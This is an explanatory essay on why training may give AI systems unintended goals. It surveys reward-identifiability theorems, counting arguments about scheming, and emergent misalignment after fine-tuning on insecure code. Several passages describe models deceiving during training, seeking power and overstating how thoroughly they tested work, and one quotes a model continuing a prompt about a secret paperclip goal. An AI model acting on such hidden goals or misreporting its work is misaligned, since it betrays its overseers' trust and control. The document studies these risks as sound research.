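On that reading the right answer is 5, and all your earlier sums fit both functions. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) applies the problem to language models, arguing that past use of a word can explain why a model uses the word correctly near its training data, but cannot justify expecting the word to keep its meaning far from that data.

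Kripke's sceptic goes further than Goodman and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains, challenges the idea that there are any facts about what words mean. That doubt is less troubling for a network's outputs, because the weights determine what the network computes for every input. There is a fact about what it would answer to 68 + 57, even if nobody has asked. Developers mostly face Goodman's problem, since they have tried some inputs and must guess the outputs for the rest. But Kripke also pointed out that people are disposed to make mistakes. Even a complete list of someone's answers would not show whether they add badly or follow a different rule correctly, and the same is true of a network's answers.

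### Rewards that leave behaviour unchanged

The mathematics comes from inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer watches an agent and tries to work out what reward function, a formal stand-in for a goal, it is maximising. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), the paper that founded the field, characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. A policy is optimal if, in every state, no other action would lead to a higher total expected reward. Each comparison between two actions gives an inequality that the reward function must satisfy, and usually many reward functions satisfy them all. A constant reward always does. If every step earns 3 points whatever the agent does, every policy is optimal, including the one the observer saw.

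One could exclude constant rewards by decree, but plenty of others would remain. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, classified the changes to a reward that leave different kinds of evidence unchanged. The best known is potential shaping:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards with each step of delay. The potential Φ can assign any number to each state, except that it must assign zero to states where the task ends.

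Suppose a robot is at a depot with a damaged parcel. It can deliver the parcel to the customer as it is for a reward of 4, or take it to a workshop for repair, which earns nothing, and then deliver it for a reward of 10. It can also wait at the workshop, which earns nothing. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, the workshop route is worth 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5, which is 1 more than the direct route. Now suppose the depot has a potential of 2, the workshop 20 and the customer 0.

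| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Depot to workshop | 0 | 0 + 0.5 × 20 − 2 = 8 |
| Depot to customer | 4 | 4 + 0.5 × 0 − 2 = 2 |
| Waiting at workshop | 0 | 0 + 0.5 × 20 − 20 = −10 |
| Workshop to customer | 10 | 10 + 0.5 × 0 − 20 = −10 |

Under the shaped reward, the workshop route is worth 8 + 0.5 × (−10) = 3 and the direct route is worth 2, so the workshop route is still better by 1. Once in the workshop, the robot would lose 10 by delivering and 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20 by waiting forever, so it delivers. The robot behaves exactly as before, although the shaped reward rewards it for entering the workshop and penalises it for delivering from there.

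The added terms cancel along any route because each state's potential enters with a plus sign when the robot arrives and with a minus sign, at the same discount, when it leaves. Only the starting state's potential remains, so every route from the depot loses exactly 2.

Potential shaping preserves the best policies in every environment with the same discount rate, so the two robots would keep behaving alike however the streets changed. This makes it less alarming than it looks, since there is little reason to call one robot safe and the other dangerous.

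Other changes to the reward are less harmless. An observer who sees only which action the robot prefers could not tell whether the reward for direct delivery is 1 or 4. The observer can learn more from an agent that makes mistakes, provided that it makes mistakes less often when they lose more reward. In the standard model of such an agent, called Boltzmann-rational, the robot would take the workshop route 73 percent of the time if that route were better by 1, and 98 percent of the time if it were better by 4 (with the model's one free parameter set to 1). Skalse and colleagues prove that the full policy of a Boltzmann-rational agent determines its reward except for potential shaping and one other kind of change, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping their average the same.

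A further change in the environment can do harm. Suppose a robot's workshop has a machine that repairs half of the parcels and shreds the other half. One reward function gives 10 for a repaired parcel and 0 for a shredded one, and another does the reverse. Using the machine is worth 5 on average under both, so the robot's choices can't show which reward function it has. Then the machine wears out and shreds nine parcels in ten. Using it is now worth 1 on average under the first reward function and 9 under the second. A robot with the second will keep feeding it parcels even if leaving the machine alone guarantees a reward of 4.

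Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any true reward and any two environments, some other reward function fits the agent's behaviour in the first environment just as well, but assigns arbitrary average values to all the actions whose consequences are different in the second. Behaviour in the first environment therefore guarantees nothing about those actions in the second. The theorem assumes that rewards can depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action itself.

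Their analysis also limits the worry. Ambiguity about a reward matters only if the candidates lead to different results in use, and as long as the environment stays the same, most of the data sources they studied contain enough information to find a best policy. Some evidence also provides much more information than watching an agent act. If people compare short stretches of behaviour and their errors follow the Boltzmann model, unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every step that can actually occur. With the shredding machine, one would ask people whether they prefer the parcel repaired or shredded. People who never erred would reveal less, because their answers would show the order of their preferences but not the strength. Evidence from several environments can also narrow the possibilities. But real data are finite, and as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, real people do not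 err exactly as the model assumes.

### When the agent may also be irrational

The Boltzmann model specifies how the agent makes mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens when the observer doesn't know this. They studied a machine that tries to infer a human's preferences, but the same mathematics applies when a human tries to infer a machine's.

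Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent by a pair (p, R), where R is its reward function and p is its planner, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the agent's rationality and biases. A pair is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π. Any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces π regardless of the reward, and that pair is compatible with π. So behaviour alone cannot rule out any goal. More observation would not help, because they already assume the observer knows what the agent does in every state.

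Someone who loses at chess every evening may want to win but play badly, or may be good at chess and losing on purpose. Similarly, the agent that followed its partner to the wrong spheres may have been pursuing the intended goal badly or a different goal competently.

Most people would reply that the simpler explanation is the better one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing, and find that some absurd explanations do very well by it:

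- The agent has no preferences, and its planner simply outputs π.
- The agent gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever π prescribes and 0 for anything else, and it always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The agent has the negative of that reward, and it always takes the action with the lowest.

Applying the planner to the reward in any compatible pair produces the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. A few short instructions turn the policy into any of these three pairs, so none of them is much more complex than the policy. The three are therefore about as simple as a compatible pair can be.

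We cannot tell a goal from its exact opposite by preferring the simpler explanation of an agent's behaviour. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward as its negative. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), because the two minus signs cancel. If (p, R) is the correct account of an agent, (−p, −R) fits the same behaviour and takes hardly any more code to write down.

These results hold for programming languages in which basic operations, such as putting a minus sign in front of something, are short, but one could invent a language in which the correct account is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also believe that the correct account of a human is much more complex than the absurd ones. They offer this only as a conjecture, and the result about opposite goals does not depend on it. A correct account would have to record, for instance, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what people will pay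 for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational.

If an observer knows an agent's whole policy and the agent stays the same, its goal mostly doesn't matter for safety. But people attribute goals partly to predict what an agent will do when it changes. If a chess player who keeps losing takes lessons, the losses should stop if the player was trying to win, but come sooner if the player was trying to lose. Developers need this kind of prediction for AI systems because the systems' planning improves from one version to the next.

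People can judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that people did not learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a few of them, with enough data, would suffice to infer the rest. The proof does not show whether the assumptions that work for humans would also work for a neural network.

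### Training in an ambiguous environment

The uncertainty discussed so far is that of an observer. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) show how it enters training. They study how to get an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including on matters its developers cannot check.

Developers train with some objective U on a limited set of distributions. Friedl and colleagues define goal-environment ambiguity as the situation where U and another objective Ũ have the same set of optimal policies on every one of those distributions. The ambiguity is dangerous when Ũ diverges substantially from U, meaning that under some other distribution every policy that is optimal for Ũ scores very badly on U. The maze in which every door is red is ambiguous between reaching doors and reaching red things.

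Their example is a system that labels computer code as correct or incorrect. A human engineer supplies the training labels, all of which are right. The system might learn to predict whether the code is correct, or it might learn to predict what the engineer would say. Both policies would score perfectly in training. They differ on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice, which the second policy would label correct. People would most want the system's help with that kind of code.

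An agent is robustly capable if it adopts an optimal policy under every distribution in question. The lemma is roughly that if a training procedure may return any agent that is robustly capable on the training distributions, and the environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, then the procedure may return an agent that competently pursues Ũ in new situations, with bad results by U. This follows almost immediately, since an agent that does well by U in training and pursues Ũ elsewhere is one of those the procedure may return.

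The lemma depends almost entirely on the assumption that the training procedure may return any agent that fits the feedback. Real training algorithms have inductive biases, so they can favour some goals over others that fit the feedback equally well. Such a bias can also favour the wrong goal, as it did for the taxi company that always started its weights at zero. The lemma shows that correct feedback alone is not enough to guarantee the right goal.

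Friedl and colleagues reach a firmer conclusion when the engineer's feedback in training contains errors. If the errors follow a pattern that a system can learn, every robustly capable agent will predict the engineer's labels, because nothing else earns the full reward. This failure is structural, like that of the taxi company whose records had tunnel trips billed by satellite. Better labels would remove the guarantee of failure, but the ambiguity would remain as long as the engineer would err on some kind of code.

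The "impossibility" in the title therefore means that no training strategy can guarantee an honest agent if it relies only on feedback about behaviour and is indifferent in the sense above. Friedl and colleagues leave open whether other methods could, and suggest research on feedback that draws on a system's internal workings.

### Arvan's argument, and whether it proves too much

The philosopher Marcus Arvan draws a far stronger conclusion from the same kind of reasoning. In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion piece for Scientific American, Arvan (2025) calls alignment "a fool's errand". A language model can face an endless variety of prompts and situations, and researchers can test only a tiny part of them. In Arvan's example, a model might have learned to tell humans the truth, or to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight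 on 1 January 2026 and then lie in pursuit of its own goals. All the evidence up to that moment fits both rules. The date has passed, but one can write a similar rule with any later date.

This is the grue problem, with honesty in place of green. Arvan argues that it also applies to research on the inner workings of models, because that research too rests on a finite set of observations, and concludes that safety testing can offer only an illusion of safety.

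If that reasoning were enough to rule out trust, it would also rule out trusting much else. A bridge that has stood for fifty years has so far behaved exactly like one that will collapse next week. A friend who has kept every promise so far fits the rule "keep promises until it really pays not to". In the LessWrong discussion *Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible*, a commenter makes the point with a computer chip. No one could test a division circuit on all possible pairs of numbers in a lifetime, and in 1994 a faulty one cost Intel $475 million. Intel then adopted formal verification, which proves mathematically that a design meets its specification, and by the commenter's account it has not needed another major recall for a design error since.

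The reply refutes the claim that finite testing makes trust impossible, but it is less successful as reassurance, because the trust in those cases doesn't come from testing alone. Engineers understand steel and can calculate how a bridge will respond to loads that no inspector has put on it. Intel could prove things about its divider because everyone agrees on what division is, whereas nobody has a comparable specification of good behaviour for a language model. People trust friends partly because they have long experience of other people and because one friend can do only limited damage. The commenter concludes that sufficiently careful and talented people could align a superhuman AI, but offers no method and calls the task much harder than preventing memory errors in software.

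Arvan partly accepts the comparison with people. He proposes treating AI systems as societies treat human beings, with policing and social practices that reward good conduct and deter bad. But no finite record of a person's behaviour shows that they will respond to deterrence tomorrow, either. If the argument from infinite alternatives doesn't defeat this proposal, its truth alone isn't enough to defeat every other safety method.

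Arvan's better argument is that models can tell when researchers are testing them and may answer accordingly. Researchers also can't safely test how a system would behave with real power over humanity, so the evidence will never cover that case. These are reasons to doubt particular tests, and how much they matter depends on facts about the models.

### Why the theorems give no probabilities

Arvan also holds that misalignment is always far more probable than alignment, because so many more misaligned rules fit the evidence. This doesn't follow. By Bayes' rule, evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses only if it is more likely under one than the other. "Honest" and "honest until 2027" predict the same results for any test before 2027, so those tests leave the odds between them unchanged. This limits what testing can establish, but it doesn't make misalignment more probable.

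Infinitely many dishonest rules can fit the same behaviour as plain honesty, but their number alone doesn't make plain honesty unlikely. Suppose someone assigns plain honesty a probability of 0.99, "honest until 2027" a probability of 0.005, "honest until 2028" half of that, and so on, halving with each later year. The dishonest rules then have a total probability of 0.01, even though there are infinitely many of them. Someone else could assign 0.01 to plain honesty and spread the other 0.99 over the dishonest rules. The number of rules gives no reason to prefer either assignment.

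The proofs of Skalse and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann, and Friedl and colleagues establish only which goals are compatible with some behaviour, or which agents a procedure may return. The one result that guarantees a bad outcome requires learnable errors in the feedback, so it does not apply to goal misgeneralization, where the feedback is correct by definition. A set of possible goals does not determine how probable each goal is. In machine learning, that depends on the training procedure. The taxi company's records are equally ambiguous whatever initial weights it chooses, but one choice makes a wrong tunnel fare certain and another makes it impossible.

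To put a number on the danger, one would need to know

P(bad goal | good score) = P(bad goal and good score) / P(good score)

where the probabilities run over everything chance decides in a training run. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe what a theory of these probabilities would have to explain: how the training data shape a network's internal structure, and how that structure determines its behaviour. Without such a theory, researchers can estimate the numbers by training many times and counting, as McCoy and colleagues did for one habit of syntax with a hundred copies of BERT.

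## The reply that training favours the intended goal

Arvan argues from the large number of unintended goals that fit the training record, and AI safety researchers have made more careful versions of this counting argument. Critics reply that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks could never learn anything. If training strongly favours the intended goal, the number of other goals that fit hardly matters.

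### Counting the goals that fit

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) carefully sets out the counting argument as it applies to schemers, which are models that perform well in training as a way of gaining power later, for themselves or for other AI systems. Suppose designers reward a model for collecting gold coins during each episode of training. It could earn full reward because it wants coins in that episode, because it wants something that nearly always comes with them, or because it wants the reward itself. These goals are fairly specific, whereas a schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness for all time, since almost any long-term goal might give it a reason to behave well until training ends. So more possible schemers than non-schemers earn high reward and, other things equal, one should expect a schemer.

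Carlsmith hesitates to accept this "strict" version because it treats training as a random draw from all the models with high reward. If Bob's town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, Bob may still eat Mexican because he prefers it, and training may similarly favour some models over others. Carlsmith puts more weight on a "hazy" version, which holds that a model could become a schemer in many ways, so scheming deserves substantial probability unless there is a strong reason to think training would avoid it. Carlsmith calls this argument unprincipled and informal. The report estimates the overall probability of scheming at about 25 percent for a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than human, understands its own situation and has been through standard training on varied, lengthy real-world tasks.

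Training can easily select the intended goal even when other goals vastly outnumber it. Almost no arrangement of car parts is a car, yet people build cars. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, likens counting arguments to the creationist argument that evolution could never have found working proteins because almost all sequences of amino acids are useless. Carlsmith imagines 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal. If each step of gradient descent can halve the remaining candidates, a hundred steps are enough to offset that ratio, and a large training run may have more than a million. But non-schemers must have some advantage in training. Carlsmith suggests that they might, because a schemer spends part of its computation on working out when to cooperate.

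Hubinger, who led the 2019 paper on learned optimizers, is more pessimistic in his 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* He borrows an analogy from AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris about people who follow the Bible. Christ follows it because he wants exactly what God wants, Martin Luther because he has decided to do whatever it says, and Blaise Pascal because he fears punishment if he doesn't. There is only one way to be like Christ and there are a few ways to be like Luther, but someone like Pascal, who represents the deceptive model, can have any long-term goal. Hubinger concludes that training will produce deceptive models by default.

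### Why the same count would rule out learning

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody of the counting argument. A network that generalises must compute a fairly specific function, but one that has only memorised its training examples can do anything on new ones. There are therefore "more" memorising networks, so we should expect training to produce one.

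Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers (counting from 0000) and 19,999 possible sums. About 10 to the power of 430,096,561 different functions get all 992 examples right. A function drawn at random from these would get only about one in 20,000 of the remaining pairs right, and the share of functions that get even half of those pairs right is too small for standard mathematical software to compute. Yet trained networks generalize to new pairs. Larger networks can represent more functions, so by the same reasoning they should generalize worse, but they usually generalize better.

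Belrose and Pope cite experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks can represent the bad functions. The researchers rewarded a classifier for failing on a separate set of examples and found weights that fit the training data almost perfectly but did barely better than chance on new data. Many of these bad solutions lay close to the good ones, but ordinary training avoided them and reached 98.5 percent accuracy.

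The parody shows that training doesn't pick at random from all the functions that fit. It shows less about goals, because its evidence is mostly success on held-out data. The hundred copies of BERT also did very well on held-out data, and they still diverged on HANS. Belrose and Pope add that good scores usually carry over to somewhat different test sets as well. This supports their argument, but underspecification concerns the cases where good scores don't carry over.

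They trace the error to the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probability if we have no reason to favour any of them. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a post from May 2026, illustrates the problem using Bertrand's paradox, a puzzle about how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside. The probability is 1/3 if you pick the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if you pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if you pick the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc. A "random" chord has no definite meaning until someone says how to choose it, and the same is true of a random goal.

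Carlsmith replied, in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, that we often do divide probability among the possibilities when we know little. If one of a town's thousand inhabitants is a murderer, it seems reasonable to give each inhabitant a roughly one-in-a-thousand probability of being the murderer, even though the murderer was not chosen at random. Critics of counting need to explain why this is reasonable and counting goals is not. According to the 2026 post, counts do provide some evidence, but that evidence is weaker the less the counts reflect how developers train these systems.

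### Weighting the solutions

Suppose one intended goal and a thousand unintended ones fit the training record equally well. Suppose also that training favours goals with short descriptions, so that each extra bit in a goal's description halves the probability that training reaches it.

| The thousand unintended goals | Probability of the intended goal |
|---|---|
| Same length as the intended goal | 0.1% |
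| Each 10 bits longer | 51% |
| Each 20 bits longer | 99.9% |
| 999 are 20 bits longer, one is 5 bits shorter | 3% |

If a thousand rival goals each take ten more bits to describe than the intended goal, each is 1,024 times less likely, so together they are about as likely as the intended goal. With twenty extra bits each, they are together only about a thousandth as likely. But a single rival that is five bits shorter than the intended goal is 32 times as likely, and it outweighs all the other goals combined. Under this kind of bias, the main danger comes from simple alternatives, even if there are few of them.

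*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* uses the same arithmetic to argue for optimism about its own proposed system, which would weigh scientific theories in this way and explicitly favour short ones. A theory with a hidden agenda needs extra bits to encode the agenda, and it probably also predicts the data less well. The paper also calls for more research on the threat.

In the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, Hubinger replies that a proper counting argument already includes such weights, because it counts programs rather than functions. A short program leaves most of the available space free to contain anything, so a simple rule for addition can appear in far more programs than a long table of memorised sums can. The count therefore correctly predicts that networks generalise.

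Hubinger argues that schemers can still be more likely than the intended model by the same method. Suppose the intended goal takes 30 bits to describe. A schemer takes 20 bits to encode "want something in the long term" and another 40 to specify what. Any particular schemer is then about a billion times less likely than the intended model. But every setting of those 40 bits yields a schemer, so there are 2⁴⁰ of them, and together they are 1,024 times as likely as the intended model. If the first part took 40 bits instead of 20, they would together be 1,024 times less likely. The numbers are only illustrative, and Hubinger acknowledges that one could dispute whether the first part is shorter than the intended goal.

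Belrose and Pope see no reason why reasoning about abstract programs should apply to neural networks. In a later comment, Belrose expected that whatever simplicity networks favour is unrelated to Kolmogorov complexity, the program-length measure that Armstrong and Mindermann used. Hubinger agrees that real training is not purely a preference for short programs, but defends the formalism as a way to avoid mistakes in reasoning. This defence answers the parody of the counting argument, but the argument's conclusion now depends on how much weight training gives to different goals, which nobody has measured.

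Another participant in the same discussion asked what counting still adds once the weights determine the answer. After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses of a biased coin, one can be confident that its probability of heads is close to 0.6, even though almost every possible value is wrong. The participant also recalled the game in which agents learned to run to the right because the coin had always been there. When researchers moved the coin in only a couple of percent of the training episodes, the agents learned to seek the coin. They didn't learn any of the astronomically many strange goals that would also have fitted the mixed episodes.

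The coin game is good evidence that modest variety in training can remove an ordinary proxy goal. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) claims more generally that as systems become more capable and experience more kinds of environment, misgeneralization becomes rarer and narrower, much as it does in humans. In his talk, Hubinger assumes that sufficiently varied training will eventually force every surviving model to understand exactly what its designers want, but a model that understands this could still be pretending to share their goal. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, notes that the agents in the coin game were nowhere near capable of such pretence. Their good behaviour is therefore little evidence about models that are.

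### What gradient training finds simple

Several findings suggest that networks favour simple solutions. Hubinger's talk describes work by Mingard and colleagues, who compared training networks by gradient descent with drawing weights at random and keeping only those that happened to fit the data. The two methods had similar chances of arriving at any given solution, so much of the bias seems to be present before training starts, in the way random weights translate into functions. Carlsmith cites related evidence that random weights produce simple functions more often than complicated ones. Some networks also fail at an arithmetic task for a long time and then settle on exactly the right algorithm.

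Training can be strongly biased towards the wrong rule. In another of Hubinger's examples, a network learns to distinguish blue objects of one shape from red objects of another, and is then tested on the same shapes with the colours swapped. Networks always classify the objects by colour. A designer who wanted this would conclude that training favours the intended rule, but one who wanted the network to classify by shape would get the wrong rule on every rerun.

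Belrose and Pope argue that the known biases work against scheming specifically. Networks tend to learn functions whose output changes only slightly when the input does, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle signs that it can escape. Scheming also seems to need long chains of if-then reasoning, which they expect to be hard for networks that behave like collections of shallower ones. These considerations don't apply to a plain proxy goal. For example, the agent that followed its partner to the wrong spheres didn't have to change its behaviour suddenly.

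The meaning of "simple" is also much less clear for goals. A network that sorts images by colour may do so because colour is easy to compute from the pixels. But a language model that acquires a goal late in training already has thousands of concepts, so the goal's simplicity depends on how much more the model needs in order to pursue one of them. "Pleasure" is arguably a simpler concept than *wabi-sabi*, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty. But once a model has both concepts, Carlsmith sees little reason why pursuing *wabi-sabi* should take many more parameters than pursuing pleasure.

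Carlsmith gives a rough upper limit on how many parameters a simpler goal could save. A model with 2⁵⁰ concepts could give each one a 50-bit label. If a parameter stores one bit, choosing a simpler concept as the goal would save at most about 50 parameters in a model with a trillion. Carlsmith therefore thinks schemers gain very little from having simpler goals, and guesses that their extra reasoning is a larger disadvantage.

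How much 50 bits matter depends on why training favours simplicity. If simple solutions do well only because they free capacity for other uses, saving 50 parameters makes a negligible difference. If each bit halves the odds, as in the table above, 50 bits change them by a factor of about a million billion. Carlsmith distinguishes these two mechanisms but does not settle which operates.

The first would weaken both optimistic and pessimistic arguments. Suppose a model already has the concepts "what the user needs" and "what the user will praise". If pursuing one takes about as much capacity as pursuing the other, a bias towards simplicity hardly favours either where both earn the same reward. That bias reliably leads networks to learn the rule for addition, but here other influences, possibly including the random seed, would determine the goal.

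A preference for simplicity could lead training away from the intended goal even when the data distinguish that goal from its rivals. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, so training may produce a crude substitute even though only the intended behaviour fits the data perfectly. *Patterning* (2026) reports a related theoretical result by Elliott and colleagues that Bayesian reasoning in reinforcement learning can favour a simple policy over a complex one that earns more reward. Under the halving rule, a policy whose description is 50 bits shorter than its rival's remains more probable until the data favour the rival by more than 50 bits. More data can overcome this advantage if they include the situations in which the cruder policy does worse.

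### Whether there is a goal to get wrong

Belrose and Pope also question whether it makes sense to count goals. The counting argument is most natural if a model has a "goal slot", whose contents could change while the rest of the model stayed the same. They consider this design wasteful, because a model that could pursue any goal would have to keep a lot of information that its actual task doesn't need. They expect training to produce many habits that different situations trigger, and regard a "goal" as an outside observer's summary of those habits.

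Even an explicit internal objective might not govern behaviour in the way people fear. Proponents of this reply imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes plans for operations, a second network estimates the chance that each plan will lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. If there are an enormous number of plans, they expect the system to pick one that exploits quirks of the second network, such as cleaning the operating room constantly and never operating, rather than one that involves blackmailing the hospital into cancelling surgery.

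The example makes scheming look less natural, but the patients still don't get their operations. Underspecification also remains without goal slots, because two sets of habits can produce the same behaviour throughout training and different behaviour elsewhere. Belrose and Pope say that training only has to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to encounter, but they acknowledge that it is an open question which of a model's learned patterns will prevail in unfamiliar ones. On their view, then, the threat model needs restating as this open question about behaviour.

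### Mostly the right values, with exceptions

Training might also succeed with most values and fail with a few. In one scenario from Forethought's *How important is the model spec if alignment fails?*, a set of rough research notes, a model learns most of the values in its model spec, along with some unprincipled exceptions that earned it a lot of reward. A model spec is a document in which a developer describes how a model should behave.

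The exceptions would mostly involve values that the model was often rewarded for violating. Honesty is an obvious candidate, because human raters may mark down a true answer that contradicts their firm opinions, and a model may score higher by exaggerating the quality of its work. Forethought also describes two other ways training could partly succeed. The model might learn only the values that are easy to check, or it might acquire some values early, before it can fake good behaviour, and keep them.

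Exceptions that earned reward are structural failures rather than underspecified ones, because the feedback favoured them. But training may leave underspecified how far an exception extends. A model that has learned to overstate how thoroughly it tested a program might do so only in programming, whenever nobody can check its work, or whenever the truth is unwelcome. If the training data contain only the programming cases, all three versions fit. Current language models seem more likely to have the intended values with some exceptions than to have either a perfect copy of those values or a hidden plan for power, but Forethought offers this as a guess and does not test it.

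### What experiments would have to show

Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less, while Carlsmith's estimate is 25 percent for the models described above. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rates one route to deceptive alignment anywhere from very unlikely to plausible, depending on the model's inductive biases and on how people use it.

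Training the same model repeatedly can address part of the disagreement. Hubinger distinguishes high path dependence, in which small accidents early in training lead to very different models, from low path dependence, in which every run reaches nearly the same solution. Hubinger's evidence includes the hundred copies of BERT for high path dependence and the work by Mingard and colleagues for low path dependence, and Hubinger leaned slightly towards low. To test this for goals, an experimenter would train many copies without any feedback on situations where the intended goal and a proxy diverge, and then observe what the copies choose in those situations.

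The claim that training favours the intended goal is supported only if the copies consistently choose that goal across many pairs of goals that the experimenters fixed in advance. If the copies agree on the proxy, the bias is strong but harmful, as it was for the designer who cared about shapes. If they split, the bias is too weak to determine which goal they learn. Those who expect trouble need to find one of these two results after ordinary training, in tasks not designed to produce it, and show that it persists when the training data is realistically varied.

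Showing that a failure is rare takes many training runs. If one run in four produced a bad goal, the chance of eleven good runs in a row would be about 4 percent, so a small experiment could cast serious doubt on a rate that high. But to show by counting alone that the rate is below one in a thousand, with 95 percent confidence, an experimenter would need about 3,000 runs without a failure. Nobody can afford to train a frontier model that many times, so optimists also need a theory of inductive bias that makes correct predictions in smaller models and continues to hold as models grow.

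Scheming is harder to test for than ordinary proxies, because a competent schemer would act on the intended goal whenever it suspected an experiment. Hubinger cites research in which deceptive reasoning survived safety training in large models but not in small ones. But the researchers had deliberately trained the models to deceive, and critics in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay objected that deception arising from a model's own goals might respond differently. Researchers would have to find a schemer that nobody had deliberately made to show that training produces them. Ruling this out would require a test that a schemer could not recognise, or a way to read a model's goals from its internal workings.

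## The view that pretraining decides how values generalize

Some researchers think that pretraining on vast amounts of internet text largely determines which values a language model ends up with. They agree that fine-tuning examples are consistent with many different values, but they expect what the model has already learned to determine which of these it adopts, much as the taxi company's starting weights determined its tunnel fare. Developers choose the pretraining text, so on this view they could steer the model's values. If they don't, those values will depend on whatever the internet happens to contain, including a good deal of fiction about robots that kill people.

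### Insecure code and malice

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python code, in which the assistant supplied code with a security hole and didn't mention it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. Evans describes some of the answers in *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk about this research. When asked for three thoughts about humans and AI, the model might reply that AIs are superior and should enslave humans. Other answers gave dangerous advice or expressed admiration for the Nazis, though the model often answered normally too. The later GPT-4.1 gave bad answers considerably more often. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

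The team trained other models for comparison. A model trained on secure code showed no misalignment, and one trained on insecure code that users had requested for a stated reason showed almost none. A model trained to comply with harmful requests behaved very differently from the original model, which still refused most such requests. The comparison with requested code is the most informative because the assistant writes insecure code in both cases, but only unrequested insecure code suggests that it intends to harm the user.

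The feedback in this experiment was bad, so the result isn't goal misgeneralization. But the examples leave open how far the malice should extend. A model that sabotages code but is otherwise friendly would fit them as well as one that is malicious everywhere. Evans points out that nothing in the training data pushes the model back towards good behaviour in other situations. The malice was still partly tied to code, since the models gave more misaligned answers when the researchers phrased questions like coding tasks.

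The researchers also fine-tuned base models, which have been pretrained but not yet trained as assistants. On questions in the coding format, these models became even more misaligned than the assistants, so the tendency doesn't depend on earlier training as an assistant.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same effect without any code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Training on wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, whichever field they came from, while training on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

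Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested four smaller open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. After fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, the models gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions 17 to 35 percent of the time. The rate was at most 0.5 percent after fine-tuning on good advice in the same fields.

### Selecting a character

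To predict how a story or a forum argument continues, a model has to represent the aims and personalities of the people in it. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, think that pretraining therefore teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, each fine-tuning example is evidence about who the Assistant is, and training on it makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that question.

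Bayes' rule shows why the user's request matters so much. Suppose the model initially favours a helpful Assistant over a malicious one by 99 to 1. A helpful but careless programmer leaves an unmentioned security hole in 2 percent of programs, and a malicious one does so in 20 percent. Each insecure example then divides the odds by ten:

99 : 1 → 9.9 : 1 → 0.99 : 1 → 0.099 : 1

After three examples, the malicious character is about ten times as likely as the helpful one. But if the user had asked for the security hole, both characters would supply it, so the odds would stay at 99 to 1 however many examples the model saw. These numbers are invented, and real training is less abrupt. Evans reports that misaligned answers gradually become more frequent, along with the insecure code.

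Marks and colleagues give an example of a character that seems to come from fiction. They wrote the start of a private line of reasoning for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which mentioned not revealing its secret goal, and let the model continue. It wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example in stories about AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's later training rewarded this goal. However, the way a model completes a leading sentence shows which characters it can play, not necessarily what it would do without the prompting.

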